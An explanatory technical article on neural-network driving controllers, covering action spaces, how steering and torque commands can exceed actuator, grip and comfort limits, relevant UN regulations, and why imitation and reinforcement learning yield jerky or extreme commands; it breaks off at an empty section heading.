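# Impossible commands, saturation and smoothness as safety signals in neural-network driving controllers

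## How a neural network steers and drives a car

A learned controller is a neural network whose output sets a vehicle's steering, drive or braking. It learns to drive from recordings of human driving or by trial and error, usually in a simulator, rather than from rules written by engineers. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach back to Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small network that computed a steering wheel angle from camera and radar images and kept a test vehicle in its lane on public roads. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard in support of European approval, reports that owners have now covered more than 10 billion km with the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) feature, and that the core of the feature is a network that learned to imitate good human driving.

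Such a network may command a wheel movement faster than the steering motor can make, a corner tighter than the tyres can hold, or a stream of small left-right corrections that no human driver would choose. These signals are attractive as warnings because engineers can log them on every drive without waiting for a crash. They are an imperfect measure of safety, however. A slow steering mechanism may filter out an extreme command before it affects the car's motion, and a controller with perfectly smooth output can still drive into a parked lorry.

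### The control loop

Driving software runs in a loop, many times a second. At each step, sensors deliver camera images and measurements such as the car's speed. The network turns these into a command, which is its output at that step before any limit applies. A limiter, if the car has one, clips or rejects commands outside set bounds. What remains goes to the actuators (the electric steering motor, drive motor and brakes), which carry it out. The tyres convert wheel angle and torque into forces on the road, and the car moves. This realised motion can differ a good deal from the command. The cameras then record the road from a new position and the loop starts again, so each output of the network affects its next input. An example car has a wheelbase (the distance between the axles) of 2.8 m, a mass of 1,800 kg, wheels of 0.33 m radius, a tyre friction coefficient of 0.9 and a control step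 of 0.1 s.

Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, describes the steering part of this chain for a research tractor steered by a network of only 253 parameters. Every 0.05 s the network outputs a steering rate, the speed at which the front wheels should turn, of at most 15° per second. Software adds these rates up into a target angle and clips that angle at 30°. The wheels begin to follow the target after a delay of 0.45 s. They respond slowly and cannot turn beyond 34°.

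The 15° per second is a rate limit, the greatest change in a command or actuator position allowed per unit of time. At 30° the target angle is in saturation, meaning that a command or actuator is at its limit and asking for more has no effect. The 0.45 s is a pure delay, or dead time, during which the actuator does not respond. Lag is a gradual response, which Oksanen models with a time constant of 0.75 s. After a sudden change of target, the wheels cover about 63% of the distance in the first 0.75 s, then 63% of the remainder in the next 0.75 s, and so on.

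Together these delays leave the wheels well behind the target angle. Suppose the tractor is running straight and the network commands full left. The target angle reaches 30° after 2 s, when the wheels have reached only about 13°. A controller whose only input was the wheel angle would keep commanding more, and the wheels would continue turning after they no longer needed to. Oksanen's network therefore also receives the target angle and its own last four rate commands, which include commands that have not yet taken effect. Four commands span 0.2 s, which matches the dead time of the simulated tractor on which the network first learned but is less than half the dead time of the real one. Oksanen had two large language models rewrite the weights for the slower steering, and the resulting networks steered the real tractor without an intervention, which is when a safety driver takes over.

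### Two ways of training

In imitation learning, the training data pair what a human driver saw with what the driver did, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the driver's. Recordings are plentiful, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that imitation is still the dominant source of supervision. Its known weakness is distribution shift. Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to come back from the edge. A network that drifts there has few examples to follow, and its small errors compound. An early solution was to shift and rotate the recorded images as though the car had strayed, and pair them with a steering command that leads back. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), working at the driver-assistance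 company comma.ai, let the network drive during training so that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. It drives in a simulator that is itself a neural network and generates the camera pictures. The simulation includes wind and a delayed steering response, so the network trains with something like a real actuator before it drives on a road.

Reinforcement learning needs no driver to copy. The network acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training shifts the network towards actions that earn more of it. Bári and Palkovics (2025), in *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar*, rewarded a simulated race car for the distance it covered along the track in each step. They added a bonus for finishing a lap and penalties for leaving the track and for outputs outside the permitted range, but did not reward comfort. The network completed its first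 laps after about 15 million steps, but needed about 230 million to finish laps consistently without the random variation that training adds to its actions. At 20 steps a second, that is more than four months of non-stop driving, which is why most of this training happens in simulation. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to improve a driving model that is already trained. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), this second stage tunes only the part of the network that generates actions.

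### What the network may output

A learned controller's action space is the set of commands it can choose from and the quantity those commands control. The common action spaces differ in how much work they leave to the car's other systems.

| Output | Unit | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | degrees | A steering controller turns the wheels to that angle |
| Steering rate | degrees per second | Software adds the rates up into an angle |
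| Curvature (1 / turning radius) | 1/m | A vehicle model converts it into an angle |
| Steering torque | N m at the steering motor | The motor applies it; the angle depends on the resistance it meets |
| Drive or brake torque | N m at the wheels | Motors and brakes apply it; the acceleration depends on mass, slope and grip |
| Acceleration | m/s² | A speed controller finds the torque or brake pressure |
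| Jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | m/s³ | Software adds it up into an acceleration, then proceeds as above |
| Path | positions over time | A tracking controller works out steering and speed |

A network that outputs a steering angle can command full left at one step and full right at the next, whereas one that outputs a steering rate can only start the wheels turning towards a new angle. In the racing controller of *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an output of 1 or −1 turns the steering left or right at its maximum speed, and 0 holds the present angle. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfort by Construction* that this smooths the steering angle but does not limit the resulting accelerations. A network can also output jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, but a single jerk command barely changes where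 the car goes, which makes it harder for the network to learn by trial and error what its actions do. Tampuu and colleagues mention that curvature is a practical output because it describes the turn itself, whereas the turn produced by a given steering wheel angle depends on the car's geometry.

"Torque" has two easily confused meanings in this field. One is the torque at the driven wheels, which pushes the car forward or holds it back. Dividing it by the wheel radius gives the force at the road. A total of 1,000 N m at the wheels of the 1,800 kg example car yields about 3,030 N, enough to accelerate it at 1.7 m/s². Bári and Palkovics' network sets this torque directly, with a separate value for each of the four wheels.

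The steering motor applies torque to turn the front wheels against the resistance of the tyres and steering gear. How far the wheels turn depends on speed, load and whether the driver is holding the steering wheel. Neural networks rarely set this torque themselves. In the electric power steering system described in *Robust H∞ Position Controller for Steering Systems* (2024), the driving software requests an angle or a steering-rack position, and a separate position controller calculates the torque needed to reach it. In the release notes for its driver-assistance software, *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai distinguishes production cars that accept torque requests from those that accept angle requests. If a car accepts torque requests, the current and maximum torque are available to the software, so it can calculate how close the steering is to saturation. If a car accepts angle requests, the maximum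 angle can change with speed, and the software has to estimate the remaining margin from the lateral acceleration achieved so far.

### From steering angle to motion

Whether a steering command is mild or violent depends on how fast the car is going. The usual tool for working this out is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. If the front wheel stands at an angle δ to the car's axis and the wheelbase is L, the rear axle travels on a circle of radius L / tan(δ). A car that goes round this circle at speed v changes its heading at

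yaw rate = v · tan(δ) / L

and its lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration in the turn, is speed times yaw rate:

lateral acceleration = v² · tan(δ) / L

For the example car, a front-wheel angle of 2° gives a circle of about 80 m radius. At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the yaw rate is 0.12 rad/s (7°/s) and the lateral acceleration is 1.2 m/s², as in an ordinary bend. At 30 m/s, the same angle would give a lateral acceleration of 11.2 m/s², which is more than the tyres can hold. The formula still produces this value because it has no term for grip. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the model as close to real vehicles at the moderate lateral accelerations of everyday driving, which is the range where it can be trusted.

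How quickly the steering changes matters as much as how far it changes. If the example car, travelling at 10 m/s, steers from straight ahead to 2° within one 0.1 s step, its lateral acceleration rises by 1.2 m/s², a jerk of about 12 m/s³. Making the same change over a full second reduces the average jerk to a tenth of that value.

### What current systems output

Research has moved towards networks that output a trajectory, a series of future positions, instead of direct steering and throttle commands. Guan and colleagues call the trajectory the dominant interface, partly because benchmarks can score it and software can check it for collisions before the car follows it. Direct commands need less engineering, but the survey lists unstable actuation and difficult safety checks among their risks. The tracking controller that follows a trajectory can hide the network's weaknesses, which matters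 when control signals are used as evidence. The controller can also pass those weaknesses on. If each new trajectory disagrees with the one before, the controller must follow a target that keeps jumping, and *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) treats this inconsistency as a direct cause of unsteady control.

Several recent systems sit between the two. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) outputs 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature at 0.1 s intervals, and simple motion equations turn them into a 6.4 s path. Its developers first trained on raw positions but found that sensor noise disturbed the learning. They also smooth the human driving data before training, and the vehicle's low-level controllers typically smooth the path again. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli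 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two quantities over 3.2 s. Acceleration ranges from −3 to 2 m/s², and curvature reaches 0.2 per metre in either direction, which is a turning radius of 5 m.

comma.ai's network outputs a desired curvature and a desired acceleration for the next moment. Earlier versions of openpilot divided the work differently: the network predicted the path a human would take in the same scene, and a conventional optimiser worked out how the car could reach it. With *openpilot 0.10*, in 2025, the company removed the optimiser from steering altogether, and from speed control in the mode where the network sets the speed. The network now has to produce a feasible motion from the car's present position itself.

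Less is publicly known about Tesla's system. The technology site KOCPC, reporting on a talk by the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a network that generates control commands such as steering and acceleration. But Tesla's own dashboard uses the term "driving trajectory", so outsiders cannot tell at what point the system converts a path into a wheel angle. Fully direct output is also still used in research. The network in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) generates several candidate combinations of throttle, steering and brake and selects one.

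### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation runs a network on a sequence of recorded images and compares its outputs with the recording. The next image is the same whatever the network outputs. In closed-loop evaluation, the controller drives in a simulator or on a road, so its earlier commands affect its later inputs.

The first method, scoring commands against a recording, is inexpensive and repeatable, but a wild command has no consequences. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this leaves several things unmeasured, including how errors build up and whether the model can recover from them. Guan and colleagues observe that steering and throttle commands are especially hard to score this way because the same command can have different effects depending on the state of the vehicle. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues tested 45 driving models both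 against recordings and by having them drive. Tampuu and colleagues report that the models' mean squared error against the recording correlated only weakly with their success rate when they drove (r = 0.39). Mean absolute error correlated more strongly, at above 0.6, but is still an imprecise predictor of whether a car will reach its destination.

Closed-loop results depend on what the simulator allows a car to do. Rothenhäusler and colleagues examined a simulator in which a network can switch from full braking to full throttle within one 0.1 s step. Networks trained there avoided collisions through abrupt, last-second manoeuvres, with accelerations and jerks far outside the comfort envelope, a set of bounds based on what people do or tolerate. Those manoeuvres made the collision figures look good, and the researchers conclude that such figures measure how permissive the simulator is more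 than how well the network drives.

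## When a steering or torque command is physically impossible

A steering or torque command can exceed four limits: the actuator's range, the speed at which the actuator can move, the force the tyres can pass to the road, and the comfort envelope of ordinary driving. A car cannot carry out a command that exceeds any of the first three, but it can leave the comfort envelope and sometimes should, for example to swerve hard around a pedestrian. A count of "impossible" commands that includes such swerves mixes possible commands with impossible ones.

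### The steering motor's range and rate

Front wheels turn only as far as their mechanical stops, which were at 34° on Oksanen's tractor. If the stops on the example car are at 35°, a command of 50° produces only 35° at any speed, so comparing the command with a fixed limit of 35° is enough to detect the excess.

Checking a command against the rate limit also requires the current position of the wheels. Suppose the steering motor can turn the front wheels at up to 0.8 rad/s, or 46° per second. In one control step of 0.1 s they move at most 4.6°. If a network commands −10° at one step and +10° at the next, the wheels would have to turn 20° in 0.1 s. Both angles are well within the steering range, but the turn takes 0.44 s. At 30 m/s the car travels 13 m in that time, and the network issues four more commands before the wheels reach +10°.

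All these angles are at the road wheels. The steering wheel turns much further. With a 15:1 steering ratio, 46° per second at the road wheels is almost 700° per second at the steering wheel, so a limit in degrees is ambiguous unless it is clear which wheel it refers to.

Designers can build range and rate bounds into the network's output. In Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026), a network trained by reinforcement learning commands forward jerk and the steering rate of the front wheels. During training, software samples each command from a Beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, and scales it to a bounded physical range. The network therefore cannot command a steering rate outside that range. But the simulated car follows the kinematic bicycle model, which ignores grip, so a series of permitted steering rates could still add up to a steering angle that requires more grip than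 any tyre could provide at the car's speed.

### Grip

The greatest sideways acceleration the tyres can sustain on a flat road is roughly the friction coefficient times gravity. For the example car that is 0.9 × 9.81, or 8.8 m/s². Under the bicycle model, a front-wheel angle of 10° at 30 m/s implies

30² · tan(10°) / 2.8 ≈ 57 m/s²

which is more than six times what the tyres can supply. Solving the same formula for the angle gives the largest one the car can use:

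largest angle = arctan(L · μ · g / v²)

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. At 30 m/s the result is about 1.6°. At 5 m/s, the 10° that was absurd on the motorway gives a lateral acceleration of only 1.6 m/s², a gentle turn.

| Speed | Lateral acceleration implied by 10° | Largest angle within grip | Angle that gives 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 1.6 m/s² | 45° (beyond the 35° stop) | 19° |
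| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.3 m/s² | 14° | 4.8° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m/s² | 3.5° | 1.2° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 57 m/s² | 1.6° | 0.5° |

The mechanical stop limits the steering angle below about 6 m/s, and tyre grip limits it above that speed. The rate limit gives no protection at motorway speed either, because at 30 m/s the steering motor can cross the whole usable range, from 1.6° left to 1.6° right, in 0.07 s, less than one control step.

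The 1.6° figure is approximate because the bicycle model ignores slip angle. A tyre produces sideways force only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. In most production cars the front tyres need a larger slip angle than the rear ones, so a car near its limit needs somewhat more steering than the formula gives. This extra angle does not shrink with speed, so the real bound falls a little more slowly than the inverse square of speed. Even with this correction, a 10° command at 30 m/s is still physically impossible.

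A command that exceeds the tyres' grip also looks different in a log from one that exceeds the steering motor's range or rate. At 30 m/s, the motor can still turn the wheels from straight ahead to 10° in about 0.2 s. That angle describes a circle of 16 m radius, but the tightest circle the tyres can hold at that speed has a radius of about 100 m, so the front tyres slide and the car runs wide. If the command were beyond the motor's range or rate, the commanded and measured wheel angles would differ. Here they agree, and the discrepancy appears only in the yaw rate or the lateral acceleration.

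Weather also changes the bound. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, plausible on a wet road, the largest angle at 30 m/s drops to 0.9°. With 0.2, as on packed snow, it drops to 0.35°, and the car's lateral acceleration cannot exceed 2 m/s². A bend that is ordinary on a dry road can then be physically impossible to follow at the same speed.

### Drive and brake torque

A total wheel torque of 2,000 N m accelerates the example car at about 3.4 m/s². Reversing it to −2,000 N m brakes the car at the same rate, so the acceleration changes by 6.7 m/s². If this happens within one 0.1 s step, the jerk is about 67 m/s³.

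Both torques are well below the tyres' limit. The tyres can transmit a force of at most μ · m · g, about 15,900 N, which at the wheel radius is a torque of roughly 5,200 N m for the four wheels together. The switch is violent because it is so fast. How much of the 67 m/s³ jerk reaches the passengers depends on the actuators. An electric motor can reverse its torque within a few hundredths of a second, while friction brakes take longer to build up pressure.

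The cap of 5,200 N m assumes that all four wheels share the work. They do under braking, but a car that drives only one axle can use only the grip under that axle, which is about half the total if the weight is evenly spread. Turning uses up grip too. The tyres have one budget for both directions, and to a good approximation

(forward acceleration)² + (lateral acceleration)² ≤ (μ · g)²

Cornering at 3 m/s² lowers the torque cap only slightly, to about 4,900 N m. At 8 m/s² the cap falls to about 2,200 N m, and a brake command that would be moderate on a straight road could make the car slide. Checking steering and torque separately would miss this.

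The maximum drive torque also depends on speed, because power is torque times rotational speed. At 30 m/s the example car's wheels turn at 91 rad/s. A motor with a maximum power of 150 kW can then supply at most 1,650 N m at the wheels, so it can't deliver a command of 2,000 N m, though it could at 20 m/s.

### The comfort envelope

People normally drive within a much smaller region inside these physical bounds. Bae and colleagues described that region with the Occupant's Preference Metric in *Self-driving like a human driver instead of a robocar* (2019). Its five parameters are the maximum forward acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration, longitudinal jerk and lateral jerk. The lateral limits are the same to the left and right. The braking limit is higher than the forward acceleration limit because people tolerate harder braking than acceleration.

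Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who use this envelope in their simulator work, describe the sources of its three profiles. The tightest is based on public-transport data about when standing passengers lose their balance. The "normal" profile uses thresholds for seated occupants, and the "aggressive" profile uses the extremes observed in human driving. Each profile lies strictly inside the next. Even the aggressive profile stays well within what a car can physically do, but essentially no human driver would choose a motion outside it.

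The researchers apply these limits to the realised motion at the rear axle. A commanded steering rate becomes a sideways jerk in proportion to the square of speed. At constant speed and small steering angles,

lateral jerk ≈ v² · steering rate / L

with the steering rate in radians per second. At 30 m/s, the example car reaches a jerk of 5 m/s³ when its front wheels turn at only 0.9° per second. At 5 m/s the same jerk requires 32° per second. The steering motor can manage 46°, so at anything above about 4 m/s it is fast enough to exceed 5 m/s³, and at motorway speed it is about fifty times faster than it would need to be. This helps to explain why the networks that Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained without an envelope broke the aggressive limits most often in lateral jerk.

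A car can also exceed the lateral jerk limit without moving its steering. Lateral acceleration depends on speed, so braking in a bend changes it, at a rate of

2 · lateral acceleration · forward acceleration / v

If the example car takes a bend at 10 m/s with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², this term alone is 3 m/s³. A check based on steering as the only source of sideways motion would not link any of it to the brake command.

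### Limits in UN vehicle regulations

Vehicle regulations set numerical limits that resemble a comfort envelope but serve a different purpose. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while a human driver remains responsible. It requires the system's actions to remain controllable for that driver, allowing for reaction time, and lists limits on steering output as one way to do this. The driver must not need more than 50 N of force to override the steering.

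The manufacturer specifies the lateral acceleration up to which the system will keep the car in its lane.

| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane, cars and vans | 3 m/s² lateral acceleration |
| Keeping the lane, buses and heavier lorries | 2.5 m/s² lateral acceleration |
| Changing lane | 1.5 m/s² on top of what the bend itself requires, 3.5 m/s² in total |
| Lateral jerk, in both cases | 5 m/s³, averaged over any half second |

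Cars and vans may exceed a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², for example to keep up with traffic, if the system displays the situation to the driver, is giving no warning about inattention, remains predictable and controllable, and keeps to the speed limit it has detected. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) adds that the system must not have found the driver's hands to be off the task. It also introduces a tolerance that lets lateral acceleration exceed the manufacturer's own figure by up to 40% for up to two seconds, as long as it exceeds the regulatory limit by no more than 0.3 m/s². A car specified for 2 m/s² may briefly reach 2.8 m/s², and one specified for 3 m/s² may reach 3.3 m/s².

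An earlier proposal for UN Regulation No 79, which covers steering equipment, was less strict. It would have let systems exceed a 3 m/s² limit by 40%, up to 4.2 m/s², for two seconds to handle bends that tighten unexpectedly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) records that the Dutch expert opposed the proposal and lists it as withdrawn.

Regulation No 171 is much less specific about forward motion. Acceleration and braking must remain "manageable" for the driver and surrounding traffic, except where safety requires harder braking. During a lane change, planned braking may not exceed 2 m/s² unless a collision is imminent. The general requirements on acceleration and braking set no numerical limit on forward jerk to compare with the torque switch's 67 m/s³.

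The half-second average also loosens the lateral jerk limit, because it allows lateral acceleration to change by up to 2.5 m/s² in any half second, however abruptly. Suppose the example car, travelling at 10 m/s, steers from straight ahead to 2° in one step, back to zero in the next, and so on. If the wheels followed exactly, each step would have a jerk of about 12 m/s³. But the rises and falls would largely cancel, so the half-second average would never exceed 2.5 m/s³, and the car would meet the limit while twitching five times a second. Rothenhäusler and colleagues calculate jerk from one 0.1 s step to the next, which would capture every twitch, so their figures can't be compared directly with half-second averages.

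A command can stay within the limits and still be unsafe. Suppose the example car is in the middle of a straight lane and the system wrongly steers left, building up lateral acceleration at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 3 m/s². After one second the car has moved about 0.8 m sideways. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it is almost at the line. One second is also the shortest reaction time that the amended regulation normally lets manufacturers assume for a driver whose hands may be off the wheel.

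These figures are for driver assistance. Self-driving cars come under separate rules, which a UN forum approved in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies the new regulation as No 185.

### Why a fixed limit on steering angle is a poor test

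Steering angle alone is a poor test for dangerous commands in a log, because lateral acceleration also depends on speed. A threshold of 10° would flag an ordinary junction turn at 5 m/s on a circle of 10 m radius, which needs almost 16° but has a lateral acceleration of only 2.5 m/s². It would miss a 5° command at 30 m/s, which implies 28 m/s², three times what the tyres can hold. Lowering the threshold to 1.6° would catch that command, but it would also flag every bend with a radius under about 100 m, which includes most corners in a town.

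A different fixed angle would not solve this, because the bound is inversely proportional to the square of speed and is about 36 times smaller at 30 m/s than at 5 m/s. A fixed limit on steering rate has the same problem when it is meant to bound lateral jerk, as does a fixed limit on curvature. Ceresini and colleagues allow their network a curvature of 0.2 per metre, which is reasonable when parking but would mean a lateral acceleration of 180 m/s² at 30 m/s.

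A better test converts each steering command into the lateral acceleration and jerk it implies at the car's current speed, then compares these separately with the available grip and the comfort envelope. Its accuracy is limited because a 5% error in speed becomes an error of about 10% in lateral acceleration, and because the car can only estimate the friction of the road ahead. A steering torque can't be converted this simply, so for torque commands the measured yaw rate is a better guide to what the car is doing.

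The real mistake may also be the car's speed. In a bend of 80 m radius, the example car needs a wheel angle of 2° at any moderate speed. Its lateral acceleration stays within 3 m/s² up to 15 m/s, and within the limit of grip up to about 27 m/s. A controller that enters the bend at 30 m/s and commands 2° has the right angle for the road but should have braked earlier. A limit that only cuts the angle to 1.6° would steer the car towards the outside of the bend.

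## Why learned controllers ask for such commands

The training objective often does not include the limits of a steering motor, a tyre or a passenger's comfort. A network trained to imitate human drivers can match them closely on average, and a racing network can earn a high reward for distance covered, but both may output commands that no car can carry out.

### No link between one output and the next

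Many imitation-trained networks process each camera image separately. Training draws the images in random order and averages the errors. Suppose a network for the example car is wrong by 0.1° of front-wheel angle at every step. If the errors alternate between left and right, the command changes by 0.2° every 0.1 s, which at 30 m/s means a lateral jerk of about 11 m/s³ if the wheels follow. If every error points left, the steering is smooth, but without a correction the car drifts more than a metre within two seconds. The average size of the error is the same in both cases, so training does not distinguish between them. *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild, 2023) points out that the usual training losses barely penalise errors that cause this kind of drift.

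An early student project shows how a learned controller can produce jerky steering commands. For *Learning a CNN-based End-to-End Controller for a Formula Racecar* (2017), a member of MIT's student racing team trained a network on 28 minutes of driving around a 400 m track marked out with cones. On test images, the best network's steering differed from the human's by only 0.1° on average, on a scale from −90° to 90°. But when the author ran the network over consecutive images, the steering jumped about and often hit hard left or hard right. The author attributed this to the network treating each image independently, and concluded that the network was not ready for a car.

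The two results are hard to reconcile, because a single 90° error in 900 images would by itself produce an average error of 0.1°. The average error on the training images was much higher, 6.8°, which the author attributed to outliers. The author split the data at random, so a continuous run probably included many of the training images. The author also admitted that the images and predictions may have been out of sync in the replay. The jumps may therefore come as much from bad data as from the missing link between images.

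A network can also output an angle beyond the steering's range if its last layer is a plain weighted sum, which has no built-in limits. *N2C* (Azam, Munir and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 paper by Qiu and Huang as an example of a network whose steering angles fell outside the actuator's limits. It proposes passing the predicted speed and angle to a second network, trained on human driving, which converts them into throttle, brake and steering torque. The second network's outputs pass through tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1, but they can still jump from one limit to the other in a single step.

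The form of a network's output also affects how smooth its commands are. Balesni, Tampuu and Matiisen (2023), in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models*, tested networks with the same basic architecture but different outputs on a real car, on a narrow 4.3 km section of rally road. They measured whiteness, the root mean square rate of change of the steering signal, which is higher for less smooth steering. The commands had a whiteness of 49° per second for a regression network, which outputs a single angle, and 211° per second for a classification network, which picks one of 512 angle bins.

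Classification training penalizes the bin next to the correct one as much as a bin at the far end of the range. Two distant angles can then have almost equal scores, and a slight change in the image can switch which one scores higher. The researchers tested a similar explanation on energy-based networks, which score many candidate angles and choose the best. When they gave partial credit to angles within about 5° of the human's, whiteness fell from 166° to 57° per second. Regression avoids these switches by producing a compromise between angles, but if human drivers pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, the compromise leads straight into the tree. On real roads, the team saw regression networks swerve slightly towards side roads.

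Newer systems that output trajectories have the same problem. Many generate several candidate paths for each image and follow the one with the highest score, but which path scores highest can change from one image to the next. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each new path departed from the previous one. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving, the average was 0.57 m for SparseDrive, a planner that chooses among candidates. It was 0.68 m for UniAD, which predicts only one path, so switching between candidates cannot be the only cause of these departures.

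In turns, SparseDrive's figure rose to 0.79 m. Song and colleagues' planner adds a module to SparseDrive that takes in the previous step's plans, which reduced the figure to 0.63 m. With the same module but an empty history, it was 0.81 m, so the improvement came from the previous plans and not from the extra computation.

Instability can also come from predictions of what other road users will do. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), predictions that jumped between different behaviours made one planner keep revising its path, and the car drove jerkily. A second planner, which plans for several possible futures at once, was less sensitive to the jumps.

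### Why reinforcement learning favours the extremes

Networks trained by reinforcement learning often choose the largest command available. Optimal control, the mathematics of choosing commands over time to maximise a total, shows that this can be the best choice. For example, to cover a fixed distance and stop in the shortest time, a car should accelerate as hard as it can and then brake as hard as it can. Engineers call this bang-bang control because the command switches only between its two extremes.

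Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set out when this happens. Let the command a lie between −1 and 1, and let the state s (such as position and speed) change at the rate

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) · a

The controller maximises the total over time of a reward r(s) minus a cost c(a) for using the command. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at each moment is the one that maximises

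r(s) − c(a) + p · (f(s) + g(s) · a)

where p is the amount that a small change in the state would add to the future total. Only two terms depend on the command: its cost, and its benefit σ · a, where σ = p · g(s).

| Cost of a command | Best command |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if σ is positive, −1 if σ is negative |
| Proportional to its size, c = abs(a) | 1 if σ is above 1, −1 if σ is below −1, otherwise 0 |
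| Proportional to its square, c = a² | σ / 2, cut off at −1 and 1 |

Without a penalty on the command, the expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum over an interval is at one end. A squared penalty bends the line into a curve whose maximum can lie in between. Even without a penalty, the principle does not determine the command when σ stays at exactly zero for a while. A controller restricted to the two extremes might then have to switch infinitely often to follow the best path. In a digital controller, the control step limits how fast it can switch.

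This theory applies directly to a network that outputs a steering rate, because the wheel angle changes in proportion to the command. It applies less well to steering angles on real tyres, because limited grip can make the best angle far smaller than the steering's mechanical limit. A simulator based on the kinematic bicycle model does not include this effect of grip.

Seyde and colleagues tested how far the theory applies to reinforcement learning. Standard methods have the network output the centre and spread of a bell curve, from which the software draws a command. The researchers replaced the curve with a weighted coin flip between the minimum and maximum of each command. They trained both versions with four common algorithms on simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The tasks included making two-legged and four-legged robots walk or run and swinging up a pole on a moving cart,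 but none involved a car.

The two-valued controllers generally matched the ordinary ones but fell short on some tasks. On the cart and pole with a penalty on large commands, for example, they swung the pole up but could not hold it still with small corrections. The ordinary controllers, which could choose any value, also tended towards the extremes. The researchers also trained two-valued controllers to imitate fully trained ordinary ones. These did well on every task except the humanoid robot, so the intermediate commands had contributed little.

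Penalties on large commands and on changes between commands made the behaviour smoother, as the theory predicts, but the four-legged robot earned less of its original reward and its resistance to disturbances improved only slightly. In tasks where rewards were rare, a penalty could stop ordinary controllers from learning, because they could reduce it by doing almost nothing instead of exploring. The two-valued controllers could not reduce their commands, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks.

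Recent racing work shows a similar tendency towards abrupt commands. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a network for progress along a track and penalised it only for leaving the track. One version set the wheel speed of a small radio-controlled car directly, and another set how quickly the wheel speed should change. Both did equally well in simulation. On the real car, the direct version was too aggressive, often left the track by more than 20 cm and could not complete 10 laps without crashing. The other version beat an expert human driver, with a best lap of 5.56 s against 5.85 s. An aggressive controller is not necessarily a bang-bang one, but the reward for progress did not discourage commands that the real car could not handle.

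Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* that a network trained only for speed may exploit quirks of the simulator or adopt control patterns that no professional driver would use. In a detailed race-car simulator, their speed-only network strayed an average of 0.77 m from reference lines based on professional driving. A network that also had to stay close to those lines strayed 0.29 m and was about a second faster per lap. However, these distances are only indirect evidence about pedal and steering commands.

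The faster network still used the pedals differently from the human. At two points on the lap, the human lifted off the throttle before braking, whereas the network stayed on the throttle for longer and gained time. This is closer to the theory's accelerate-then-brake pattern. The racing network in *Race to Recovery* (2026) learned to drift by trial and error, without a prescribed driving style. Drifting is far outside the comfort envelope, but expert drivers do it too, and it is the fastest way through a corner on a slippery surface. An extreme command can therefore be a skilled response to the reward that the designers chose.

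### Oscillation when the best answer is gentle

Extreme commands also appear in tasks where they are plainly wrong. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a task with a single number to control. At each step the network receives the error (the goal minus the current position), and its action is added to the position. There is no noise, delay or momentum, so the ideal action equals the error, which reaches the goal in one step.

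The trained networks instead learned something close to a switch, outputting a large positive action when the position was too low and a large negative one when it was too high. Suppose the position is 0, the goal is 0.3 and the network can only output 1 or −1. The position overshoots to 1, returns to 0 and repeats this forever. A steering controller that behaved this way would swing the car from side to side around the middle of the lane.

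The gentle action is better from the first step, so this result comes from the learning process and not from optimal control. Mysore and colleagues suggest that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local minimum, a solution that looks better than its neighbours, so small adjustments do not lead out of it. They also note that these algorithms train a controller against a learned estimate of future reward, which can be misleading. The network came much closer to the ideal when trained with CAPS, a method that penalises differences between successive actions and between actions in similar states.

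The choice of algorithm also affects how smooth the commands are. Mysore and colleagues compared two common algorithms, DDPG and SAC, on a simulated pendulum, using a score that rises with the size and frequency of fluctuations in the commands. Both earned similar rewards, but DDPG's score was about five times as high. SAC trains a controller that chooses its actions partly at random, and the researchers suspect that this helps it explore more and find smoother solutions.

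### Unfamiliar inputs

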